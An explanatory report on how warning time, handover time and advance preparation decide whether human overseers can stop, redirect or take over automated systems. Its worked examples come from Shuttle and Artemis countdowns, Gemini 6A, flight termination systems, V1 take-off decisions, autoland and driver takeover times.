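# Regaining human control of autonomous systems in a crisis: how warning and handover time change the options

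## What warning and handover time are, and how they limit the choices

Automated systems fly aircraft down to the runway, run rocket countdowns and steer cars. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without a person choosing each step, act on computer networks. Most such systems have an *overseer*, a person whose job is to watch the system and who can, at least in principle, stop it or take over. When something goes wrong, the overseer's options depend heavily on how much time is left. A *warning* is any signal that reaches the overseer before harm occurs and shows that intervention may be necessary. A *handover* is the transfer of control from the machine to a human, whoever starts it. Engineers and psychologists have studied both for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industry, and more recently in cars.

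Suppose an autopilot is landing an airliner in fog, relying on a height sensor to time the last pull-up before touchdown. The sensor fails, and a warning sounds five seconds before the wheels would touch the runway, with roughly 50 feet of height left. The pilots have no time to find out what is wrong. Their only option is a go-around, a rehearsed manoeuvre in which they call off the landing, apply thrust and climb away. Even this takes a few seconds to work, because the aircraft keeps sinking while the engines build up thrust.

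Now suppose that the same crew, in the same aircraft, sees the same sensor fault ten minutes before landing. They can compare the sensor with a second one, read the checklist and talk to the controller. They can fly the approach by hand if the fog thins enough to show them the runway, circle and wait, or go to another airport. They can also still go around if none of these works.

### Oversight, control, and what there is to regain

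*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The paper lists three ways oversight can reduce harm. Handover is the least demanding, but it still requires the human to know enough about the situation to take control safely.

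Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" in a narrower sense, for operational measures that people take before or during operation to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for review after the fact and for policy and governance, which aim to detect failures, repair them or change incentives. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs some form of control. By these definitions, an alarm that flags odd behaviour is oversight, and the command an alerted human gives to block that behaviour is control.

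These two papers draw the line in different places, since Gaube and colleagues count live intervention as part of oversight. Manheim and Homewood's line is more useful in a crisis, because it exposes cases where an overseer can see what is happening but cannot change it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) summarises the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: knowledge of the system and of what an intervention will do, the causal power to change the system's course, self-control, and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives fatigue and drunkenness as examples of lost self-control. Time bears most directly on causal power, because an intervention that takes twenty seconds to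 work cannot prevent a harm that is ten seconds away.

"Regaining control" can mean stopping the machine, redirecting it, or operating it by hand, and these make very different demands on a person. Stopping is the simplest if the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can stay for a while without harm, such as a held countdown or a parked car. An aircraft in flight has no safe state. Redirecting leaves the machine running towards a new target, as when a pilot dials a new altitude into the autopilot or a doctor replaces one output of a diagnostic program. Operating by hand is the most demanding, because the person must know the system's current state and then continuously correct what it does.

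Two further terms overlap with these meanings. An *override* is a human command that replaces or blocks what the machine is doing. To *abort* is to abandon the planned operation for a prepared escape, such as a go-around or an engine shutdown. The escape may be automatic. On many airliners, the autopilot can fly the go-around after a pilot presses a switch.

It also matters what happens if the human does nothing. Under *consent control* the machine waits for approval; under *veto control* it acts unless someone stops it in time. These are neighbouring levels on a widely used scale of automation from 2000. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that they nevertheless differ in kind, because a consent process produces nothing without the human, while a veto process runs by itself. A slow overseer therefore delays a consent system but not a veto system. Consent control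 is often safer, but only where waiting does no harm, since an autopilot that waited for approval before the final pull-up would fly into the runway.

Baum and Laux count someone as a human overseer only if that person is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and is in a position to do so. A person who approves every item without judging any of them does not qualify. Many people who hold an overseer's job do not meet this standard, and too little time may be one of the most common reasons.

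### The steps between a warning and its effect

The *time needed* for an option runs from noticing the warning to the moment when the system has responded. IDHEAS-ECA, a method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2022 for estimating how often operators fail at a task, is a good starting point for dividing up this time. It separates detecting a cue, understanding it, deciding, and carrying out the action, and adds coordination when more than one team takes part. For an automated system, the sequence also includes the transfer of control before the human acts and the system's own response afterwards.

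Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for signals, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. The search takes longer when cues are hidden, late or scattered over several screens, so a signal may be in a log for minutes before the overseer has a usable warning.

Understanding means building *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot who has been flying by hand mostly has this already, but someone who has only been monitoring may be *out of the loop*, meaning she has lost track of the system's state and must first reconstruct it.

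How long a decision takes depends on its type. The NRC's list starts with a yes-or-no choice about an action specified beforehand, followed by selecting among several options, changing an existing plan, and developing a new one. The decision to go around is at the quick end of this list. Choosing another airport is further along because it involves weighing fuel and weather.

Transferring control can take as little time as pressing a button on the control column, provided that everyone in the cockpit knows who is now flying. Acting may also be quick, but it can take longer, because the NRC counts the time to walk to the equipment, collect tools and put on protective clothing. Physical limits also determine how long some actions take. In one NRC example, operators lower the pressure in a reactor vessel by repeatedly opening and closing a relief valve, while keeping the cooling rate below a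 limit. This takes about two hours, however quickly they decide to act.

These steps need not happen in a simple sequence. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, in which every intervention produces something new to monitor. People in a hurry also change the order. For example, a pilot with five seconds left acts first and finds out the reason later, which the go-around procedure permits.

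In research on automated driving, a *takeover request* is the machine's signal that the human must resume control. The *time budget* is the time from that request until the machine reaches the limit of what it can handle, and *takeover time* is the time from the request to the human's first deliberate control input. Under an international standard, takeover time can end at "the start of manual driving". Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) explain in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that some researchers take this phrase to mean a hand on the wheel, while others take it to mean a conscious steering or braking input. They use the conscious input, which experimenters usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than a tenth of its travel.

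Takeover time therefore leaves out everything after the driver's first input, including the swerve or braking that avoids the obstacle. If the time budget equaled the takeover time, the driver would be back in control just as the car reached the problem, so Liang and colleagues express the budget as takeover time plus a buffer. Using the budgets that earlier studies recommended, they calculate an average buffer of about 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time in those studies.

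### When an option is open

*Time available* runs from the first usable warning to the *point of no return*, the last moment at which a given action can still change the outcome. The rule that links it to the steps above is short:

An option is open only if its time needed is no longer than the time available.

The NRC calculates the time available by taking the period from the start of the event until action is "no longer beneficial" and subtracting the delay before operators have received and acknowledged the cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault will cause damage after 60 seconds and the alarm reaches the crew after 45, leaving them 15 seconds. If they need 10 seconds to understand the problem and decide what to do, and another 8 to act, they will be too late. They would have enough time if the alarm came five seconds earlier, or if a standing instruction cut the time for understanding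 and deciding from 10 seconds to 5.

The system's response time must be counted only once in this sum. This report includes it in the time needed, so the point of no return is the last moment at which the *effect* of the action can arrive and still help. A nuclear analyst can instead include the plant's response time in the point of no return, which then becomes the latest moment at which operators may complete their action. Both methods give the same answer, but mixing them either counts the response time twice or leaves it out.

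Each option has its own point of no return. In the landing example, diverting becomes impossible when there is too little fuel left to reach the other airport, which may happen while the aircraft is still high and nothing looks urgent. A go-around remains possible almost to the ground. In other systems, people can still intervene after the harmful act. Manheim and Homewood mention banks that detect a fraudulent transfer after it has gone through and still reverse it. Baum and Laux observe that if a system holds its decisions until a person has checked the whole batch, that person still has control over them after many hours, because none has taken effect.

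A safe state matters so much because it gives people time to work out what is wrong. A launch team with ten seconds left cannot diagnose a strange pressure reading, but it can hold the count and then spend the afternoon on the diagnosis. This works only if somebody notices the hold. A driverless car that pulls over and waits for instructions depends on an observer to see that something is wrong, as Manheim and Homewood point out, and the operator may later use the same car for deliveries with nobody inside to notice.

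Designers also use the rule to decide which actions they may leave to people. According to GlobalSpec's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a catalogue entry for an industry standard, the criteria help determine whether operators may start or control a safety system themselves or whether an automatic device has to do it. They also help designers see when a change to the plant would make the automatic device unnecessary. Such a change could slow the accident enough for operators to act in time.

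The table shows how the choices widen as time grows. Its bands are rough orders of magnitude.

| Time available | What becomes possible | Kind of decision | The landing with a faulty height sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A prepared abort | Yes or no to an action fixed beforehand | Go-around |
| Tens of seconds | Manual takeover | Choice among a few rehearsed actions | Pilots disconnect the autopilot and land by hand, if they can see the runway |
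| Minutes | Diagnosis and advice | Comparison of causes, change of plan | Crew compare sensors, consult the controller, wait or divert |
| Hours or days | Repair, postponement or not starting | New plan, often with several teams | Mechanics replace the sensor; the flight leaves late or not at all |

The bands are only a rough guide because systems differ so much. A driver often resumes steering within a few seconds, while a reactor crew may need an hour for a manual action. Comparing the time needed with the time available works across systems. Each row usually includes the options in the rows above it, so a crew with ten minutes can still abort at the end of that time.

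With minutes or more, the overseer can also learn more about the fault. A crew that checks one sensor against another may discover that the warning was false. With only five seconds, nobody can find that out, and the pilots have to accept the consequences of the abort whether or not the fault was real. More time therefore makes less drastic remedies available and lets the overseer choose among them with better information.

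Ten minutes are of little use to an overseer who lacks permission to intervene or has nobody to call. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill, willingness, situation awareness and coordination among the things that enable a person to act, and time can make up for a lack of only some of them. An unskilled overseer may use the time to find an expert, but one without authority may use it up asking for permission.

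### Why averages mislead

So far each option has had a single time needed, as if all overseers were alike. Analysts of nuclear plants often do the same, using a single figure such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile, taken from walkthroughs, training records and interviews. This can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions, according to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

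Averages are an especially poor guide to takeover times, which Liang and colleagues report are typically right-skewed. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take far longer than the mean. Response times cannot fall below zero but have almost no upper limit.

An illustrative calculation shows what this does to a time budget. Assume that takeover times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Half the drivers then respond within 2.5 seconds, and the mean is about 2.8. The share of drivers who are late at a budget of *b* seconds is

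1 − Φ( ln(*b* / 2.5) / 0.5 ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For a budget of 5 seconds, ln 2 is 0.69. Divided by 0.5 this gives 1.39, and 8% of a bell curve lies beyond 1.39 standard deviations. The middle column below repeats the sum for longer budgets. The right-hand column assumes that the manoeuvre and the car's response take another 3 seconds after the first input.

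| Time budget | Late with the first input | Late if the manoeuvre needs 3 s more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8% | 67% |
| 7 s | 2% | 17% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 2% |

All three budgets are comfortably longer than the mean takeover time, so a designer who looked only at the mean would accept all of them. With a 5-second budget, about one driver in twelve has made no purposeful control input by the time the car reaches its limit, and two in three have not completed the manoeuvre. The 0.3% in the bottom row amounts to nearly 3,000 late drivers per million handovers.

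The spread of handover times matters as much as the median. If the median stays at 2.5 seconds but the log standard deviation rises to 0.7, as it might with a more mixed group of drivers, the mean rises only from 2.8 to 3.2 seconds, while the share of drivers who need more than 10 seconds rises from 0.3% to 2.4%.

The assumed shape of the curve may also be wrong. An ordinary symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the original example gives almost the same result at 5 seconds, about 8% late. At 10 seconds it puts the late share near one in a million, compared with 0.3% for the lognormal. Experiments with a few dozen volunteers can hardly distinguish these curves, because the difference lies among people so slow that a small sample may not include one. The figures for long budgets therefore depend most on the assumed shape, and a safety case would rely on those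 same figures.

The time available also varies. A car that detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead has 7.2 seconds before reaching it at 100 km/h and 5.5 seconds at 130 km/h, if it keeps its speed. If the time available were 5 seconds on half of all occasions and 10 seconds on the other half, 4.3% of the drivers in the original example would be late. If it were always 7.5 seconds, the average of the two, only 1.4% would be late.

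The NRC's method accounts for both kinds of variation. Analysts estimate one distribution for the time available and another for the time required, then compute the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Either time can also be a fixed number. In an NRC scenario set in a confined space, the time required follows a bell-shaped distribution and the time available is fixed at 60 seconds.

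The method then combines the probability of being late, *P*t, with the probability of a mistake when there is enough time, *P*c:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t).

If 2% of operators are late and 5% of those with enough time misread the situation or do the wrong thing, the action fails in 6.9% of cases. Extra seconds directly reduce the share of operators who are late, but may do little to prevent errors caused by a misleading display or a wrong procedure.

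### Warning before the event, preparation long before it

The pilots with five seconds left had a good option because engineers had fitted a go-around switch and someone had written the procedure years earlier, and the crew had practised it in a simulator. Such preparation shortens the time needed in every event of the kind that the planners had in mind, whereas a warning tells people that a particular event is coming and lengthens the time available in that event alone. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish interventions that policies and guidelines fix beforehand from those that overseers work out on the spot.

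When there is too little time to intervene, people can only prepare in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which is over before anyone could correct it. A person can still set its sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers, and can revise these settings after seeing how the car behaves. They treat this as a different kind of control from live intervention. The person judges whether the limits on all such decisions are tight enough, rather than whether one decision was acceptable.

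Limits set in advance work well for systems whose behaviour engineers understand completely. Manheim and Homewood cite the fuel injector pump, which runs too fast for anyone to oversee, so designers control it through strict limits. They think this approach fails when the surroundings change or when nobody has bounded what the system may do, because designers can no longer list the situations the limits must cover. Preparation therefore works best against failures that somebody foresaw. When a failure is unforeseen, an overseer needs time during the event to work out a response, and so depends on the warning.

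The two also depend on each other. A crew with ten minutes' warning can divert only if someone loaded enough fuel before departure. Preparation also goes out of date, sometimes without any change to the machine. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a person taking over when rain blinds the sensors. The plan fails once the family starts using the car to send the children to school, because nobody in the car can drive, even though the takeover request comes as early as before.

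## Launch: what can be stopped, and until when

A rocket can wait on the pad until its engines light, because it draws power and propellant from the ground. A held countdown is therefore a safe state, but it cannot last indefinitely. Cold propellant boils off, batteries run down, and the launch window (the period in which a launch would still put the spacecraft where it needs to go) closes. If any of these runs out, the team loses a launch attempt but keeps the rocket.

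The team cannot pause a launch after liftoff, because a rocket that shuts down its engines falls. They can let the flight continue, get the crew away from the rocket, or destroy the rocket, but some of these options are available for only part of the climb. A nuclear missile launched on a warning of attack is the extreme case, because nobody can call it back.

### Holds, and who can call them

NASA runs two clocks during a countdown. The "L minus" clock shows the real time left until liftoff. The "T minus" clock counts off the steps of the procedure and stops during a *hold*. In NASA's (2026) published countdown for Artemis II, the first crewed flight of its current Moon programme, the launch team arrives almost 50 hours before liftoff. The schedule includes planned holds of 2 hours 45 minutes, 1 hour 10 minutes and 30 minutes, so some work can run late without delaying the launch.

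Gemini, NASA's two-seat spacecraft of the mid-1960s, flew on a converted Titan II missile. According to *Flight Tests*, NASA's chronology of the programme in 1965, a study of 325 missile countdowns and 205 launches indicated that built-in holds, which are planned pauses in the countdown, would prevent a great many cancelled Gemini launches.

The Space Shuttle's last planned hold came at T-9 minutes. According to NASA (1995), the Launch Director, the Mission Management Team and the Shuttle Test Director used it to ask their teams whether to proceed. If everyone agreed, the Launch Director gave permission to the NASA Test Director, who started the final nine minutes of the countdown. This was consent control, because the clock stayed at nine minutes until the Launch Director gave permission.

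From then on the launch team had veto control. The Ground Launch Sequencer, a program at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, sent the commands and compared thousands of readings with limits NASA had agreed beforehand. According to the 1999 edition of the *Ground Launch Sequencer Description Document*, the software, once set up, needed an operator only for unscheduled holds, failures and contingencies. Barbara Kennedy, an engineer who operated the sequencer, told Sloss (*STS-93 at Twenty Years*, 2019) that a computer runs such a fixed series of steps more efficiently than a person.

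For many faults, the sequencer displayed the out-of-limits reading and let the count run on to the next of four stopping points, at T-9, T-5 and T-4 minutes and at T-31 seconds. A fault that appeared at T-7 minutes therefore gave the engineers two minutes to resolve it before it delayed the countdown. If they failed, the clock stopped at T-5 minutes, just before the Shuttle's hydraulic power units started. A hold returned the countdown to consent control, because the clock restarted only when someone at the console that coordinated the teams told it to.

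There were also fewer reasons to stop as the count went on. Some limits applied only until T-9 minutes, and others until T-5 minutes, T-31 seconds or T-10 seconds. This makes sense when later stops cause longer delays, because a fault that justifies a ten-minute delay may not justify losing the day's launch.

At T-31 seconds, four computers aboard the Shuttle took over the sequence, and the count could no longer be held. The ground software continued monitoring, and a serious fault now caused a *breakout*, an automatic stop that sent the count back to T-20 minutes or earlier. A *cutoff* had the same effect, but a person triggered it by pressing a button.

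### Half a second before ignition

Barbara Kennedy had to use that button during NASA's first attempt to launch the Shuttle flight STS-93, in July 1999. At T-31 seconds she armed the cutoff and held her thumb over the button. Shortly before engine start, a screen elsewhere in the control room showed hydrogen leaking into the compartment around the engines, where ignition could have made a leak much worse. Ozzie Fish, the engineer responsible for detecting hazardous gas, called over the main voice loop to stop. Kennedy pressed the button, and the sequence stopped less than half a second before the command to start the first engine.

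According to Sloss, stopping a Shuttle count by hand takes a second or two. Fish was watching the gas reading but had no button to stop the count. Kennedy did, so Fish had to use part of that time to alert Kennedy. They had no time to ask the Launch Director or check the sensor. They succeeded because planners had already decided who could call for a stop and who would carry it out.

The leak turned out to be a false reading. Stopping for it delayed the launch by two days, whereas a shutdown after the engines had lit would have meant weeks of work before the next attempt. In that half-second, the delay that a false warning would cause grew about tenfold, although the warning's reliability did not change.

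### The last ten minutes of Artemis II

NASA planned the end of the Artemis II countdown in a similar way. A ground launch sequencer takes control at T-10 minutes, and the rocket's own computers take over at about T-30 seconds. The choices narrow in between:

| When the clock stops | What the launch team can do |
|---|---|
| T-6 minutes | Hold for the rest of the launch window, less the six minutes needed to launch |
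| Between T-6 minutes and T-1 minute 30 seconds | Hold for up to three minutes and resume; after that, go back to T-10 minutes |
| After T-1 minute 30 seconds, before the rocket's computers take over | Go back to T-10 minutes, if enough of the window is left |
| After the rocket's computers take over | End the attempt for that day |

NASA's list of steps suggests that the rocket can wait less long as launch approaches because each step makes it depend more on its own limited supplies. Just after T-6 minutes, the ground stops topping up the hydrogen in the rocket's main stage. At T-4 minutes, it stops topping up the oxygen and the power units start. At T-1 minute 30 seconds, the stage switches to its own electrical supply.

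A practice countdown in February 2026 ran into these limits. Davenport (2026), in *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal, critical milestone to launch*, reports that the team dealt with one hydrogen leak and then held for a long time while technicians finished their work at the spacecraft. The team started the last ten minutes with little of the window left, and a second leak stopped them at T-5 minutes 15 seconds. Under launch-day rules, they could have held there for three minutes, a short time to deal with a hydrogen leak. The earlier holds had used up the time they needed to go back to T-10 minutes. NASA ended the rehearsal and moved the launch to March.

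From T-5 minutes 20 seconds, while these options were closing, the crew could also escape using the launch abort system, a small rocket on top of the capsule that can pull it clear. The test director's script includes telling the commander when the system is available.

### After the engines light

A launch can still be stopped for a few seconds after the main engines start. On Artemis II, the main engines start 6.36 seconds before liftoff, and the two solid-fuel boosters light at T-0. Computers can shut down the main engines, which burn liquid fuel, but nothing can turn off a solid booster once it is lit. Starting the main engines first lets the computers check that they are working while the rocket is still attached to the pad. Shuttle computers found a fault and shut the engines down at this stage five times between 1984 and 1994. A person can add little to this check, because just pressing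 a button takes a second or two.

Once the Shuttle's boosters had lit, the launch team at Kennedy Space Center could no longer stop the launch, and responsibility passed to Mission Control in Houston.

In December 1965, Gemini 6A's engines shut down in this gap after running for 1.2 seconds, and the crew had to decide whether to eject. Wally Schirra and Tom Stafford were due to meet another Gemini capsule already in orbit. Their spacecraft had ejection seats instead of an escape rocket, and Schirra had his hands on the ring between his legs that would fire both seats.

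The instruments indicated that the rocket had left the ground. Smithsonian Magazine's *Riding the Titan II* quotes Schirra recalling that a liftoff light came on and that the control room told him the mission clock had started. If the instruments were right, the rocket had risen slightly and lost its thrust, and well over 100 tonnes of propellant was about to fall back onto the pad. The mission rules required the crew to eject. Schirra had felt no movement and did not eject.

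Schirra was right. An electrical plug that should have pulled free as the rocket rose had shaken loose at ignition, which started the clock and led automatic equipment to stop the engines. The crew waited in the capsule for more than an hour and a half before they could leave, and they flew three days later. Drew Ex Machina's *Rendezvous in Space* (2015) calls Schirra's decision a successful gamble, since ejecting would have ended the mission.

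The good outcome does not make the rule a bad one. If the clock had been right, waiting to be sure would probably have killed both men, and a rule for a decision made in seconds has to allow for that. But ejecting was also dangerous. In a test in January 1965, a faulty hatch mechanism made one seat fire too early and hit the hatch, though the modified system passed its next two tests. Stafford later said that the force of an ejection from the pad could have injured his back for months. Schirra also had evidence that the rule did not take into account. He felt no liftoff, which was stronger evidence for him than it would have been for a beginner because he had flown into space before.

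The engineers then found a second fault. Someone had left a dust cap in the engine during manufacture, and thrust was already falling when the loose plug came out and falsely signaled liftoff. According to NASA's chronology, the engine would have shut down about a second later even if the plug had stayed in. On a normal launch, the bolts holding the rocket to the pad released it about four seconds after ignition, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so the dust cap would have stopped the engine while the rocket was still bolted down.

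After liftoff, Gemini crews had a different escape prepared for each part of the climb. They could use the ejection seats for about 50 seconds, up to 4,600 metres. During the next 50 seconds, an escape meant shutting down the engines, waiting five seconds for the air loads to fall, and firing the capsule's braking rockets to push it away from the rocket. Above 23,800 metres they could skip the wait. After about five minutes they would use small thrusters to get clear and then descend much as if returning from orbit. The crew had to know which escape applied at each moment, so they practised the launch phase repeatedly in simulators.

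According to NASA's launch-day log, Artemis II's escape rocket was scheduled to drop away 3 minutes 13 seconds after liftoff. After that, the capsule would have to use other engines to get clear. Automatic systems can also start an escape. In September 2022, an engine nozzle failed during an uncrewed flight of Blue Origin's suborbital rocket, New Shepard. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), found that the onboard systems detected the fault, separated the capsule and shut down the engine. The capsule landed safely.

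### Destroying a rocket that goes off course

To protect people on the ground too, a *flight termination system* uses explosive charges to tear open a rocket's tanks, so that the rocket burns and breaks up in the air instead of reaching a town in one piece. For decades, a range safety officer followed each flight on instruments and sent the destruct command by radio. In August 1998, a Titan IV lost its guidance about 40 seconds after leaving Cape Canaveral, and the destruct command was sent at 45 seconds.

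That is close to the usual time a person takes to decide. Brian Hall, a NASA manager, told Jonathan O'Callaghan for a 2023 article in *Aerospace America* that an operator typically takes three to five seconds, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. A rocket travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 900 to 1,500 metres while the officer decides. Near the launch site, that could be far enough to take it from above empty ground to above spectators.

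Automatic termination systems run on a computer aboard the rocket, which compares its position and condition with limits set before the flight. A Falcon 9 made the first launch from Cape Canaveral with such a system in 2017. Besides being fast, an onboard computer still works when the rocket has passed over the horizon and out of reach of ground antennas, which makes new flight paths possible. Engineers also no longer have to set up the ground equipment for each new rocket, a job that could take 72 hours. Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel, told O'Callaghan that SpaceX could hardly launch once or twice a week without automatic termination.

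Range officers have also made damaging decisions when they had plenty of time. Four minutes into the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, in May 2017, a programming error in ground equipment caused a loss of contact, and a safety officer destroyed the rocket at a height of 224 kilometres. An onboard system would still have had the rocket's own readings and would probably have let it fly. When a Long March 3B crashed near a village in China in 1996, the authorities had chosen not to use its termination system because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site, according to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer. The Chinese government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds.

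With automation, people make such judgments before launch, when they decide where a rocket may fly and what counts as a failure. Someone is still accountable for those decisions. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the Air Force unit responsible for the 2017 Falcon 9 launch, said he trusted the system but found the flight very tense because he was the one who had approved it.

A fast decision to destroy a rocket is of little use if the rocket does not break up. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched Starship on its Super Heavy booster for the first time, from Texas. The vehicle left its planned path and began to tumble, and the automatic system issued the destruct command. In its letter closing the investigation, the FAA (2023) describes "an unexpected delay" before the vehicle broke up. Elon Musk put the delay at 40 seconds, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX Struggled to Destroy Its Failing Starship Rocket*.

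SpaceX said that all the detonators fired, but their effect is less clear. Musk said that the tanks took far too long to rupture and that the denser air lower down probably helped to destroy the vehicle. An engineer who studied the video frame by frame saw gas venting just after three minutes. The charges may have made a hole that was too small to break up the vehicle. Automation had saved the few seconds a person would have needed to decide, but the vehicle then took 40 seconds to break up, eight times Hall's estimate for the slowest operator. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico. The same failure just after liftoff could have endangered thousands of spectators.

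Musk's remedy was a much longer detonating cord, the explosive line that cuts the tanks open. SpaceX's accident report listed 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the flight safety system. The FAA required the company to show it had carried them out before flying again. By mid-September 2023, SpaceX had begun fitting a new termination system to the next vehicle.

The automatic system triggered again on that vehicle's flight in November 2023. MyRGV, a Texas news site, quotes the FAA's finding that it did so in line with the flight safety rules. This is evidence that the trigger worked, but it had also worked in April, so the repair has to be judged by how quickly the tanks broke open after the November trigger.

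### The take-off run and V1

An airliner's take-off raises the same problem, except that a pilot usually makes the decision. The crew can still stop during the take-off run, but every second the aircraft gains speed and has less runway left to stop on.

*V1* is the highest speed at which the crew can take the first action to stop, such as braking or closing the thrust levers, and still come to rest on the runway. The crew must therefore decide to stop before the aircraft reaches V1, even though it is often called the decision speed. Pilots work out V1 before each flight from the aircraft's weight, the weather and the runway.

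The certification rules also require that if an engine fails just before V1, the aircraft can continue on the remaining power and reach a height of 35 feet within the distance available. The aircraft therefore becomes able to continue after an engine failure before it is too late to stop. Rocket designers try to create the same overlap between successive escape methods during the climb.

US rules allow for human delay in two places. The speed assumed for the engine failure must be far enough below V1 for the pilot to recognise the failure and act, and FAA guidance sets this recognition time at no less than one second. The calculated stopping distance must also include an extra two seconds' travel at V1. The extra distance covers ordinary differences in how quickly crews work the controls and is not meant to give pilots two more seconds to decide.

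An illustrative case shows how little those seconds buy. Suppose that V1 is 150 knots, or 77 metres a second. A warning comes late, and the crew take their first action one or two seconds after V1. Until then the engines are still at take-off power, adding 2 metres a second to the aircraft's speed every second. The brakes then remove 3 metres a second every second. With speed *v*, delay *t*, acceleration *a* and braking *b*, the extra runway used is

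*vt* + ½*at*² + [(*v* + *at*)² − *v*²] / 2*b*.

The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the last gives the extra braking distance from the higher speed.

| Delay after V1 | Covered during the delay | Extra braking distance | Total extra runway | Speed where a prompt stop would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 78 m | 52 m | 130 m | 54 knots |
| 2 seconds | 158 m | 106 m | 264 m | 77 knots |

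The required two-second margin adds 154 metres here. That is just enough to cover the one-second delay, if the crew then work the controls as quickly as the calculation assumes. After a two-second delay, the aircraft needs 110 metres more than the margin provides, and on a runway of exactly the required length it runs off the end at about 50 knots. Real crews often have more room than this, because many take-offs use a runway longer than required and the official calculation for a dry surface leaves out reverse thrust.

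Because there is little time near V1, airlines decide in advance which warnings justify a stop. Below about 80 or 100 knots, depending on the aircraft, crews stop for almost any fault. Above that speed they stop only for a few serious problems, such as an engine failure, a fire or a clear sign the aircraft will not fly. Many aircraft also suppress minor alerts during the fast part of the takeoff run. Researchers have modelled whether the pilot or a computer should decide near V1, but either way someone has to set the reasons for stopping beforehand, as NASA did for the Shuttle.

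After V1 the rule is to continue the take-off, on the assumption that the aircraft can fly. In March 2017, an MD-83 leaving Willow Run airport in Michigan could not fly, because wind had damaged its elevator while it was parked. The captain pulled back on the controls after V1 and the nose did not rise. He rejected the take-off, knowing he was past the speed for it. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and all 116 people on board survived. Like Schirra, the captain went against the written rule because of something he could feel.

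## Landing: taking over when there is no way to wait

An airliner can circle while its crew work on a problem, as long as it has fuel. On final approach, however, it loses about 12 feet of height every second, and the crew must either land or climb away. A craft descending to the Moon is more constrained because there is no air to support it, so it can stop its descent only by burning fuel. It can escape by firing an engine and climbing back to orbit, but then it cannot attempt the landing again.

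### Decision height and alert height

Pilots landing in poor visibility must start a go-around at a set height, the *decision height*, unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights to land. On the most common instrument approach, the decision height is about 200 feet above the runway. For an automatic landing in fog it can be lower, often 50 feet, and the most capable systems need none.

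The height to which a crew may descend without seeing the runway depends on what the automatic system does when part of it fails. A *fail-passive* system disconnects after a fault and leaves the aircraft flying steadily, but a pilot then has to finish the landing or go around, so the pilots must be able to see the runway by about the last 50 feet. A *fail-operational* system has spare equipment, so it can still complete the landing after a single fault.

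Fail-operational systems have an *alert height*, commonly 100 or 200 feet, which depends on the design of the aircraft. It determines what the crew do about a fault:

| What goes wrong | Above the alert height | Below the alert height |
|---|---|---|
| One of the duplicated parts fails, but the rest can finish the landing | Go around, or use a higher decision height if visibility and time allow | Continue the automatic landing |
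| The automatic landing system fails completely, or the aircraft strays too far from its path | Go around, unless the pilots can see to land by hand | Go around, unless the pilots can see to land by hand |

The same minor fault can therefore call for opposite actions if it appears a second earlier or later. Below the alert height, another fault would have to follow very soon to do any harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remaining equipment fails once in 10,000 hours, and that the last 100 feet and the roll along the runway take 36 seconds, or a hundredth of an hour. The chance of another fault in that time is then one in a million. If the first fault had appeared five minutes earlier and the crew had carried on, they would have run about nine times that risk, even though they had time to respond.

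Engineers and regulators make this comparison years before the flight so that pilots don't have to make it in fog with eight seconds left. Many airliners also stop displaying minor faults in the automatic landing system during about the last 200 feet of descent, much as they suppress minor alerts during the fast part of the take-off run.

A go-around remains possible below the alert height, but the aircraft sinks before it climbs. Suppose it is descending at 12 feet per second, the pilot takes one second to react, and the descent then slows by 3 feet per second every second. The aircraft loses 12 feet during the delay and another 24 feet before it stops descending. A go-around that starts at 50 feet descends to 14 feet before climbing, while one that starts at 30 feet touches the runway. Designers allow for this, and an aircraft whose wheels touch briefly can still climb away. Once the pilots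 select reverse thrust on the runway, they must stop, because the engines may not all return to forward thrust in time.

### An emergency landing without a handover

The crew of an airliner choose the airport and set up the approach before the automatic system lands the aircraft. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for smaller aircraft, can start when someone presses a button, or by itself when the pilots appear unable to fly. It selects the airport and sets up the approach itself, broadcasts spoken messages to controllers, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. The aircraft is then in a safe state, but it is blocking a runway.

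The first reported use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, was carrying two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged by itself, flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed safely.

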